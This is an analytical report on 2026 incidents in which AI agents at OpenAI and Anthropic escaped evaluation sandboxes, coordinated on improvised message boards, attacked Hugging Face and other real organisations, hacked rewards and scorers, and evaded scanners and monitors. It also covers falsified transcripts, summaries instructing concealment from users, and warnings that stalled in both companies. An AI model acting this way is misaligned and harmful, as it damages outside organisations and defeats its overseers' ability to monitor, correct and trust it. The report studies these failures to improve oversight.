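The agents soon set up a new message board by a different method. METR found that roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the board between 8 and 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those 1,200 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, so a responder who checked once a day could have missed all of the board's early growth.

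On 9 July, before they broke into Hugging Face, agents took control of an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and they later used it as a base for the main attack. (Modal says its own platform was not compromised.) On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Early on 11 July the agents extracted the first confidential data from a Hugging Face server, and that afternoon they ran their first commands on one. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and found that over 90% of them quickly joined in.

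METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the test's automated scorer, although news reports often described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. The agents had worked out how to generate the answers themselves within hours of setting up the board. In their written reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would also check whether they had reached an answer by the intended method. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

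The test setup was itself a warning sign, separate from any network or login activity. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI gave these tasks, with very large reasoning budgets, to a model it had trained to be persistent. It could have noticed this combination without catching an agent misbehaving, because its own results showed which tasks were unsolved, although it would have taken some imagination to predict that tasks that may be impossible to solve as intended would lead to an attack on another company.

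Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but most of those joined anyway. A few refused. One agent described what others were doing to Hugging Face as "clearly unethical". Chain-of-thought monitoring is meant to detect such statements, but OpenAI was not running its monitors on these evaluations. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, apparently to test a way to fool the scorer. Its more detailed counts are rough because the amount of material forced it to delegate most of the reading to AI agents it considered unreliable.

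OpenAI did not knowingly stop the attack. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at once, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR thinks some outside process probably ended them but could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

### Discovery

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. Less than two weeks earlier, agents in a hacking test had compromised an OpenAI server, and agents had been using exposed Hugging Face credentials since May. Someone who knew about both signals might have asked a different question, but there is no indication that any one person at OpenAI did.

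An alert about unusual account activity on OpenAI's own network finally exposed the agents at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own investigation, in which it had also come across OpenAI's package service. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

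OpenAI detected an attack on its own network and, while investigating it, found the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's network after 13 July, Hugging Face might well have made the connection first.

### The signals and their lead times

The table measures lead time to 11 July, when the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems.

| Signal | Who saw it and how they read it | What they did | Where the warning failed | Lead time |
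|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May: agents probe the package service and leave notes | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has disclosed | Nothing | Seen | None |
| About 26 May: message board and disallowed internet access | An internal team; its reading is not public | No known response | Escalated, and perhaps recognised | 46 days |
| 27 June: port sweep | Responders, who traced it to agents using the board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop | Acted on, and perhaps recognised | 14 days |
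| 4–6 July: outage and administrator-level compromise | Responders and leaders, who saw a compromised server | Rebuilt the service; evaluations resumed on 7 July | Recognised only in part, so the action was too narrow | 6 days |
| 16 July: Hugging Face's disclosure | OpenAI staff, who read it as another company's breach | Asked about OpenAI's data | Recognised | 5 days late |
| 19 July: unusual account activity | Responders, who linked it to the agents and then to Hugging Face | Stopped the runs | Passed every stage, but after the harm | 8 days late |

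The lead time for the whole incident is about 46 days, counted from the first detection, an observation that OpenAI dates to around 26 May. Each lead time would be two days shorter if counted to the Modal break-in on 9 July instead.

The warnings failed at different stages, so fixing one stage would not have been enough. Better monitoring might have caught the notes in early May, but it would not have changed the advice on 27 June, when the monitor worked as intended. The table probably understates failures at the first stage. The slow changes during training, for example, were discovered only because OpenAI later reviewed millions of transcripts.

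All three lead times were long enough for OpenAI to take its first containment steps. On 20 July, once it understood what was happening, OpenAI blocked access to the package service from the research environment and denied the sandboxes outbound network access. These first steps took about a day, and even the shortest lead time was several times longer.

Stopping the run on 27 June might not have been enough to prevent the intrusion. OpenAI interrupted its cyber evaluations in early July, fixed one flaw and restarted them, and the agents were back on the internet within hours. The 14 days would have helped only if someone had used them to investigate why agents in separate sandboxes were communicating with each other.

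### What the public record leaves out

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. This is the most serious gap for judging oversight. OpenAI's published accounts do not explain why the on-call staff thought the June run could continue, how many other alerts they were handling, or whether they had heard about the May observation. METR mentions that OpenAI approved the restart on 7 July, but nobody has said who approved it or what evidence they had seen.

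It is also unknown whether the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee heard of any signal before 19 July. OpenAI's technical report mentions them only at the end, where it describes the governance review of the investigation and repairs. OpenAI's first disclosure, on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026), likewise mentions the committee as overseeing the review that followed.

The advisory group and the committee may have had no formal reason to hear about the warnings. The advisory group's published role covers models that approach a capability threshold, and the committee's covers major releases. The model that led the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. If neither body knew anything until late July, everyone may have followed the rules as written, and the rules would have had to be different for the committee to know more.

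Several researchers told METR in late July or August, after the investigation had begun, that the models involved had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May. Their statements don't establish when they learned of this, or that the problem was widely known before the investigation.

OpenAI's chronology may omit other warnings. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees had told executives months earlier that monitoring of the tests was inadequate. California has also sued OpenAI. According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report that relays NBC News, the complaint states that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 cases and had made 27 of them public. No court has yet tested these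 claims, but if they are accurate, the signals in the table are a small and possibly unrepresentative part of what staff had to deal with.

### How much should OpenAI have seen?

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its post of the same day changed "could have" to "should have", which admits fault rather than just the possibility of a different outcome. The post added that weaknesses in how the company responded to and escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. Metz and Stone used the milder wording in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, while Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concluded that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warnings.

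OpenAI points out that the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in the package service, in a sandbox the company had tested. This is a fair reason for not predicting the exact route, but a less convincing one for not acting on the earlier signals. The first message board didn't rely on any flaw, and a responder can stop a run without knowing how an agent will escape. By 6 July, OpenAI also knew that its agents could find an unknown flaw in this service, because it had just reported one to JFrog. Restarting the evaluations the next day with the service still in place depended on there being no other flaw they could find.

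California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to run models it knew to be dangerous in a defective test environment without enough supervision. His statement is covered in TRT Haber's Turkish report *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. Bonta is a party to the case, and whether the attack was foreseeable is partly a legal question. An attack on Hugging Face in particular was probably not foreseeable in any ordinary sense, but by early July it seems to have been reasonable to expect that agents would get out again and do something unauthorised.

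The better defence is that the warnings look clear only in hindsight, though its strength depends on the signal. It is strongest for the May signal. The notes in the package service may have been one oddity among hundreds at the time, and no public message from the team that saw them suggests otherwise. A reasonable engineer might have logged a bug and moved on, although agents reaching the internet against the rules should have prompted more than a bug report.

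The defence is weaker for the 27 June alert. The responders themselves had linked it to the message board and to movement through the network, so investigators did not have to work out its meaning afterwards. The responders may not have realised how serious it was. Knowing how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless would help in judging their response, but OpenAI hasn't published that number.

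OpenAI's leaders can reasonably say that in July they did not know about the board, and it would be unfair to judge them as though they had. The company as a whole can't claim ignorance, because other staff had known about the board for more than a week.

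## What else have AI companies' internal checks caught or missed?

The Hugging Face intrusion was one incident at one company, so its missed warnings may not be typical. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both described other problems in training, testing and internal use. The company's own staff or software was first to find most of these problems, but the time this took varied widely. Anthropic reversed one fault within about three days of training, but took about seven months to learn that a model it was testing had broken into real organisations' systems.

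| Case | What went wrong | Who found it first | How long after it began | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, February 2026 | The model learned to play to its graders during training | Anthropic | Within about three days of training | Anthropic discarded the three days and changed the training tasks |
| Anthropic's training tasks, April 2026 | Over 10% had faults, some of which rewarded cheating | Anthropic, during a freeze of about a month | Not public | Anthropic fixed the tasks before using them again |
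| OpenAI's long-running model, disclosed July 2026 | The model got around its sandbox and a security scanner | OpenAI, during limited internal use | Not public | OpenAI paused access, added monitoring and restored limited access |
| Anthropic's exposed reasoning | Training graders could read the models' reasoning | Anthropic | After the fault had affected three models | Anthropic overhauled its training software |
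| OpenAI's exposed reasoning | The same fault, in several released models | OpenAI, using a new automated scan | After the training runs had ended | OpenAI studied the effects and published them |
| Anthropic's hacking tests, from January 2026 | Models broke into real organisations' systems in four incidents | Anthropic, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | About three months for an April incident, seven for the January one | Anthropic stopped the tests, told those affected and added live monitoring |
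| A file uploaded as a source, October 2025 | An OpenAI model put a file online so that it could cite it | OpenAI | Apparently about seven months | OpenAI disclosed it in September 2026 |
| Posts on a dormant wiki, spring 2026 | OpenAI's agents wrote to an outside website | OpenAI knew, but outside researchers published first | Not public | OpenAI promised rules for disclosure |

### Faults that Anthropic caught in training

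Reward hacking can start with faults in *environments*, the automatically scored tasks that companies use to train their models. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code during training, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive caveats to its answers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company discarded three days of training, returned to a version saved before the model had learned these habits, and changed the environments.

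This is the clearest early catch that either company has described. A note in a code comment does no damage, and a busy engineer could easily have ignored it. Somebody recognised it as a sign of reward hacking, and somebody with enough authority gave up three days of work on a major model. A year earlier, the company did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to cheat until late in training.

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to judge each one that the automated monitors flagged. In April, the company froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments in use for faults such as cheatable scoring and broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repairs.

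To find out what such faults can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which earlier models had cheated or reviewers had judged cheating possible. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' infrastructure. It also tampered with its own reward and repeatedly tried to evade monitoring. No ordinary model that Anthropic tested in the same cyber simulations misbehaved as badly. The experiment is good evidence that faulty environments can lead to serious misbehavior, but weaker evidence of how much harm the April faults would have done, because Anthropic chose all 80 environments for being open to cheating, while most environments in an ordinary training mix are sound.

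Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags from the monitor as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't say how many flags were wrongly dismissed or why, though a growing queue is one plausible reason. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, which should prevent some of these mistakes but will probably also give reviewers more work.

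### The model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. When something blocked it, the model often kept trying, while earlier models tended to stop and return to the user. The company's tests before deployment missed this behavior, and OpenAI caught it later, after people inside the company had begun using the model.

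In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results from a public benchmark only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox to do this. In another case, a security scanner blocked the model's attempt to use a login credential, so the model disguised the credential and tried again. It wrote in its reasoning, and told the user, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

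OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new tests based on these failures. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions. A new monitor follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately, and it can pause the work and alert the user. OpenAI then restored limited access.

OpenAI presents this as a success for gradual deployment, and it mostly was. The pause came while few people had access, and the known harm was slight. Other people entering the benchmark saw the model's method before the company took it down, and six later record entries cite it. Still, this was an incident rather than a near miss, because the model had already got out of its sandbox.

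OpenAI may also deserve less credit for its monitoring than the outcome suggests. The model published its work on a public website on its own initiative, which made the escape hard to overlook, and cases that reveal themselves are the easiest test of an oversight group. Mowshowitz observes that these models were largely escaping to announce that they had finished a task, and that OpenAI might never find out if a model escaped for some other reason.

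Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. OpenAI did not publish a catch rate, and its engineers had built the safeguards around failures like these.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July and wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since it began restoring access several weeks earlier. On the same day, its staff worked out that agents in a hacking evaluation had broken into Hugging Face. The assurance was not necessarily false, because it covered one model's internal use and the intrusion came from an evaluation, but anyone who took it to cover the whole company would have been badly misled.

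### Graders that could read the models' reasoning

Chain-of-thought monitoring becomes less reliable if the software that scores a model during training can read the model's reasoning, because the model may learn to leave out whatever lowers its score. Anthropic and OpenAI both try to keep the reasoning hidden from that software, and both discovered in 2026 that they had failed to do so.

At Anthropic, a technical error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). Anthropic had already found a separate, much smaller leak in Opus 4.6, so it knew this kind of fault could happen, but the larger leak still went unnoticed through three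 models.

The article argues that somebody could have found the larger leak by reading 100 random samples of what the graders received. The arithmetic supports this, since a random sample of 100 would miss every affected episode only about once in 4,000 attempts if 8% of episodes are affected. The smaller leak affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so the same check would have had less than a 1% chance of catching it. Whoever read the samples would also have to know that the reasoning was not supposed to be there. Redwood Research says it is speculating, but guesses that many groups were building environments and nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this mistake. It estimates that noticing the problem would take one person a few hours, and that a reasonably reliable process would take a couple of weeks of work.

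Redwood Research adds that Anthropic did not rely much on chain-of-thought monitoring to argue that its models were safe, and that the company is probably more careful with the checks it does rely on. That is a fair reason not to generalise from this one fault.

The same article praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding the error, but OpenAI then disclosed that it had made the same mistake. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the company had built a tool to detect this kind of training and run it on past training runs. For one released model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored about 1.5% of the training attempts. A random sample of 100 attempts would have had about a 78% chance of including at least one of these. The earlier praise was reasonable given what OpenAI had published, which illustrates how little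 outsiders can learn when a company reports no problems.

OpenAI investigated whether the mistake had made its models harder to monitor and concluded that it probably had no substantial effect. The reviewer at Redwood Research mostly agreed, and estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern from the mistake. The reviewer still gave a tentative 3% probability that the models had learned not to mention misaligned goals or other alarming things in their reasoning. OpenAI could not rule this out by reading the released models' reasoning, because it would look the same if the models had nothing alarming to mention. The reviewer also judged that the published evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

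### Break-ins that sat in Anthropic's logs

Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. By 24 July it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misconfiguration at Irregular, an outside company that builds and helps run such tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but neither company knew that they did.

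Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company with the same name as the fictional target and gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded the company was real.

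Anthropic found the evidence easily once it looked, but for about three months nobody had looked in the right place. It later admitted that its work on monitoring had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". It watched some high-risk evaluations live, but usually ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events, and only six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic searched in July had led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of one run in ten would have missed all six slightly more than half the time. Checking every run would have avoided this problem, but a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would have raised about 1,400 false alerts alongside the six real ones.

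A live alert could have been useful because each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Mythos 5's reasoning also included a fairly explicit warning. Early in the run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", before concluding that the internet it could see was a simulation. A person reading the reasoning at that point could have checked whether the test was really isolated.

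Nobody outside had alerted Anthropic either. The two organisations it managed to reach in July had not noticed the break-ins. Security systems at the public registry where Mythos 5 had published its package removed it automatically, but Anthropic learned of the episode only from its own search. Anthropic calls that search "proactive", which is accurate in that no victim had complained, but OpenAI's disclosure prompted it. Without that disclosure, the tests might well have continued unchanged.

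The July search was also incomplete. In August, while Anthropic was assembling transcripts for an outside review by METR, it found a set of runs with internet access that the search had missed. In one of them, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out a fourth break-in. According to a later assessment by Anthropic, the company then ran a much wider search. It filtered about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million selected. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

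That is fairly reassuring, because the second search covered many kinds of work that the first left out. A capture–recapture estimate of the number of undiscovered incidents would be zero, but both searches relied on AI models to read transcripts, so both could have missed an incident that such models tend to misread.

Even after Anthropic found the right transcripts, it at first recognised only part of the problem. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment*, which concerns whether a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. It now thinks it gave too much weight to what the models wrote about their own beliefs. The models had seen considerable evidence that the internet was real, but in their reasoning they tended to explain it away.

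An automated monitor can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested whether its newer safeguards would have caught the incidents, and the ones that block dangerous actions in real time caught them reliably. A monitor that reads models' reasoning afterward caught all but the Mythos 5 case, which it missed because it accepted the model's argument that nothing real was at stake. A company that relies on written reasoning as its main source of warnings could miss similar cases.

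Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. When it built such a simulation after the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, so a handful of runs would have revealed the tendency. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, misbehaved about 30% of the time. Anthropic designed this test with the benefit of hindsight, and it expects that other gaps remain. But the conditions were not unusual, since OpenAI's agents were also working on tasks that may have had no permitted solution when they attacked Hugging Face.

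Anthropic also ran its monitors over recent internal evaluations and found several more misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere. Some of these may count as near misses. The company found them only because a worse incident had prompted it to look.

### OpenAI's September disclosures

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, its voluntary policy for disclosing such cases. According to Financial Express, OpenAI made the first of these discoveries on 16 April, when it learned that agents working together on a training task had shared files through public websites, although the task called for local files only.

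OpenAI dates three of the discoveries to 25 May. One model had used an exposed access key without permission while looking for earnings figures from a California county, and had invented the figures when it could not get them. Another had answered a question about lakes correctly but then put a file online to cite as a source. In the third case, models in separate training samples had been exchanging messages through Artifactory, the package service involved in the Hugging Face intrusion.

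The last two cases concern the summaries that models write to keep track of long tasks. On 9 July OpenAI discovered that GPT-5.6 models in training had written summaries containing instructions to hide mistakes or misconduct from the user. On 9 August it discovered that an unreleased model had been adding unrelated instructions to its summaries, and it identified 27 affected summaries. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the instructions were to disregard the model's normal constraints.

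Three discoveries on one day suggest that someone was reviewing old records, though OpenAI may have just logged them together. The upload of the lake file appears to be the incident that The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates to October 2025. If so, OpenAI took about seven months to discover it, roughly as long as Anthropic took to discover its January break-in.

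The Artifactory case is probably the observation that OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion credits to "an internal team" at around 26 May. If so, the date given in September would move the first detection back by a day, to 47 days before the intrusion. The message board would also have come to light at about the same time as two other cases of models overstepping their instructions, which makes it a little harder to see the board as an isolated oddity. OpenAI wrote the reports in September, so they do not show whether anyone made that connection in May.

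OpenAI had come under pressure to disclose more. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this.

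OpenAI officials knew about the episode and chose not to make it public, according to a Reuters report cited in Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI said the episode did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. That resemblance may be a reason not to write a long new report, but it is a poor reason to treat the episode as unimportant. A second case of known behaviour is evidence that the first response did not work, or that the problem is more widespread than the first case suggested.

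### Why these cases do not give a detection rate

The share of these cases caught early is not a reliable success rate, because the companies chose most of the cases, and not at random. Global News notes that OpenAI described its six reports as an initial, incomplete set that did not reflect the full range or severity of what its new policy covers. OpenAI also warned readers not to infer from them how often its models misbehave. By its own account, its disclosures before September were "ad hoc", and it often waited until it could combine several cases into one report.

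If the figures in California's complaint against OpenAI are right, the company had made public at most about a third of the cases in which it lost control of agents during testing. Nothing suggests that the disclosed cases are a random sample. OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a public collection of software packages.

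Counting public cases can make an oversight group look worse or better than it is. Quiet catches rarely become public, because nobody outside the company sees them and an engineer who fixes a setting has little reason to announce it. Anthropic disclosed its February decision six months later, in a post about its response to the July incidents. Misses that harm outsiders are harder to keep private. On the other hand, companies benefit from publishing catches that make them look careful, and undiscovered misses can't be counted.

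Counting only public cases can make the company with better recall look worse. Suppose two companies each have 100 precursors. The first catches 90 and publishes two of those, and four of its ten misses become public because they affect outsiders. The second catches 50 and publishes 12 of those, and four of its misses also become public. Outsiders would see the first company catch two of six (33%) and the second catch 12 of 16 (75%), although their actual recall is 90% and 50%.

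Anthropic's April freeze comes closest to supplying a real denominator, because the company reviewed its production environments as a group and reported flagging over 10% of them as faulty. That figure doesn't show what share of faulty environments Anthropic detects, and the company says only that some slip through. Its August 2026 Risk Report discloses further lapses, including, according to Mowshowitz's summary, a case of agents running without monitoring or restrictions while they had access to sensitive resources. Disclosures like this are valuable because they are unflattering, but Anthropic doesn't report how many comparable lapses it prevented.

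A single well-documented case is enough to show that a company can overlook evidence in its own logs for months, although a selective sample of cases can't show how often this happens. Both companies have now reported such cases, and both found some of them only after building a new tool or starting a new search. Their earlier checks had therefore missed problems that could have been detected.

OpenAI's new policy may produce a fuller set of cases. Fried and Sabin (2026) explain in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company is introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues, in which any employee can flag a case and ask for it to be made public. Senior safety and alignment leaders then decide what to investigate, and the company still controls what it publishes. Outsiders could judge the selection much better if OpenAI also reported how many cases employees flagged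 and how many its leaders decided not to disclose.

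## Why do warnings stall before they reach someone who can act?

Several of the 2026 warnings failed after somebody had noticed them. Sociologists have studied such failures since at least 1978, when Barry Turner published *Man-Made Disasters*. Drawing on official inquiries into British accidents, Turner found that disasters usually built up over a long period while people overlooked or misread signs of danger because the signs did not fit their beliefs about the hazards. He called these "failures of foresight". In one pattern he described, a clear and manageable problem draws attention away from a vaguer and more serious one. OpenAI's response in early July fits that pattern closely, because it repaired its package service but did not examine the agents' communication.

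Diane Vaughan extended this work in her 1996 study of the space shuttle Challenger, which introduced the idea of normalisation of deviance. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI companies. Three of the mechanisms it discusses can stop a warning on its way up: production pressure, false assurance from past success, and structural secrecy. Fear of speaking up can keep people from raising the warning at all.

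### Production pressure

On the night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, urged NASA on a conference call to delay the launch. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints would not seal in the cold. NASA officials challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it over the engineers' objections. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

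The launch schedule had already slipped several times. According to Barkett and colleagues, schedule pressure had gradually reversed the burden of proof at NASA. The agency had once required evidence that a launch was safe, but by 1986 anyone who wanted to stop one had to show it was unsafe.

The engineers could not show this. The discussion that night covered only the flights on which hot gas had damaged the O-rings, and the damage on those flights showed no clear relationship with temperature. Under the older rule, such inconclusive evidence would have been a reason to wait. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage and found that damage had occurred on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above. The data already existed that night, but nobody put them together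 in the few hours available.

According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), the two OpenAI employees got a similar response when they emailed executives about inadequate monitoring months before the Hugging Face intrusion. The executives had the authority to act, but they answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no new security measures followed.

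The newspaper saw the messages, so the exchange is fairly well documented, although the claim that nothing changed comes from the employees. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, told The New York Times that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. Executives have to weigh delay against risk, and going ahead may sometimes be right. But the reply, as reported, was about the timetable and did not address whether the monitoring was adequate, which the employees had asked about.

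### False assurance from past success

NASA and Thiokol had known about O-ring damage since 1981, and their engineers documented it openly. Each time a shuttle came back safely, they became more confident that the joint could tolerate some erosion, which made the next launch easier to approve. Vaughan concluded that the people involved were competent, mostly followed the rules and believed Challenger was safe to launch. She rejected the idea that managers had knowingly risked safety to keep to the schedule.

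Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. The 24 earlier flights were weak evidence of safety, because a vehicle with a 12% chance of being lost on each flight would still complete 24 flights in a row about one time in twenty. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100.

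NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after another known fault had come to seem routine. The shuttle's specifications did not allow debris to strike it during launch, but insulating foam fell from the external fuel tank on most flights for which NASA had pictures. Technicians repaired the damage after each landing, and managers came to see the foam as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters. Managers ordered a study but did not classify the foam loss as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required them to deal with it before the next launch.

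Foam struck Columbia's left wing about 82 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003. While the shuttle was in orbit, the chair of the team overseeing the mission looked up the argument that had justified flying after the October strike. It was essentially that nothing had changed and no earlier flight had suffered dangerous damage. She called it "lousy" in an email, but her team still treated the new strike as no threat to the flight. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

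The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers had been required to prove that the situation was unsafe, as they had before the Challenger accident, and that NASA had not fixed the organisational causes of that earlier accident. This is a discouraging precedent for any company that tightens its rules after an incident, because NASA had done the same under much more public scrutiny.

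Barkett and colleagues think AI companies make the same inference from uneventful releases, and that each such release makes it harder to argue for stricter standards. They recommend treating earlier deployments as "precedent rather than proof" and requiring new safety evidence for every generation of models. This seems right, and the case for it is stronger than it was for the shuttle, because the shuttle's design changed relatively little between flights.

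### Structural secrecy

Vaughan used the term *structural secrecy* for the way an ordinary division of work hides information without anyone intending to. The senior officials who approved Challenger's launch did not know that Thiokol had first recommended against it, or that its engineers still objected. During Columbia's flight, engineers tried three separate ways to get images of the damaged wing. Managers looked for someone with a formal requirement for the images, found nobody, and dropped the request.

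At OpenAI, one team saw the agents' message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about it. OpenAI staff spoke about the intrusion at a security conference on 5 August. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) recounts the talk and writes that the company's employees had not known about the board. Three weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that the team had seen it in May. The speakers may not have known this even that far into the investigation, although the wording is Forlini's and they may have described it more carefully.

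Warnings from outside can stall for similar reasons. Turner noticed that organisations tended to dismiss complaints from outsiders because they assumed outsiders knew less than their own staff. Independent security researchers told The New York Times that they had found flaws exposing OpenAI's internal messages and code, and that the company initially disregarded their reports. OpenAI said it took immediate action on such reports.

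### How far the comparison holds

Barkett and colleagues argue that an AI company can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure, because the mechanisms that cause the drift operate through those same processes. They also think AI companies are in a worse position than NASA was, because the companies are young, lack mature standards and face all of the mechanisms at once.

The paper's evidence comes from Challenger, the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. It uses these cases because investigators documented them thoroughly, which they did because all three ended in disaster. The paper acknowledges that such cases show how drift works but not how often it leads to failure.

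Suppose that 500 organisations show all the signs of drift and ten of them have a disaster, while another 500 show no signs and two have a disaster. Someone who studied only the 12 disasters would find drift in ten of them, or 83%. Drift would have made disaster five times as likely, but 98% of the drifting organisations would have come to no harm. Nobody can calculate the fivefold increase or the 98% without studying the organisations where nothing happened, just as nobody could see the effect of cold on the O-rings without data from the undamaged flights.

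The paper also cites a review of 33 studies in the oil and gas, nuclear, aviation, health care and rail industries, which found these dynamics in every sector. This makes it less likely that the pattern comes from three unusual cases, but the evidence is weaker because the reviewed studies were already applying the concept. The pattern is also a poor guide to which organisations will fail. If nearly every organisation under commercial pressure shows some drift, we cannot judge how dangerous OpenAI or Anthropic is by finding it there.

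The evidence about the AI companies is also ambiguous. Barkett and colleagues point to resignations of safety researchers and repeated revisions of safety frameworks as possible signs of drift, but concede that both could equally come from organisations learning under difficult conditions. To tell the two apart, they propose checking whether a company's policy changes follow new safety information, which would suggest learning, or whether its rules loosen after competitors' moves, which would suggest drift.

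By this test, OpenAI appears to have learned in August 2026, when it tightened its rules after an intrusion and after finding that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability. But one revision after a public failure is weak evidence, because even an organisation that usually drifts will probably tighten its rules then. A better test would be whether the company keeps those rules through a year without incidents.

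The comparison is probably most useful for suggesting what to investigate, such as who had to prove what before OpenAI restarted its evaluations on 7 July. It can't show how likely the next restart is to go wrong.

### Fear of speaking up

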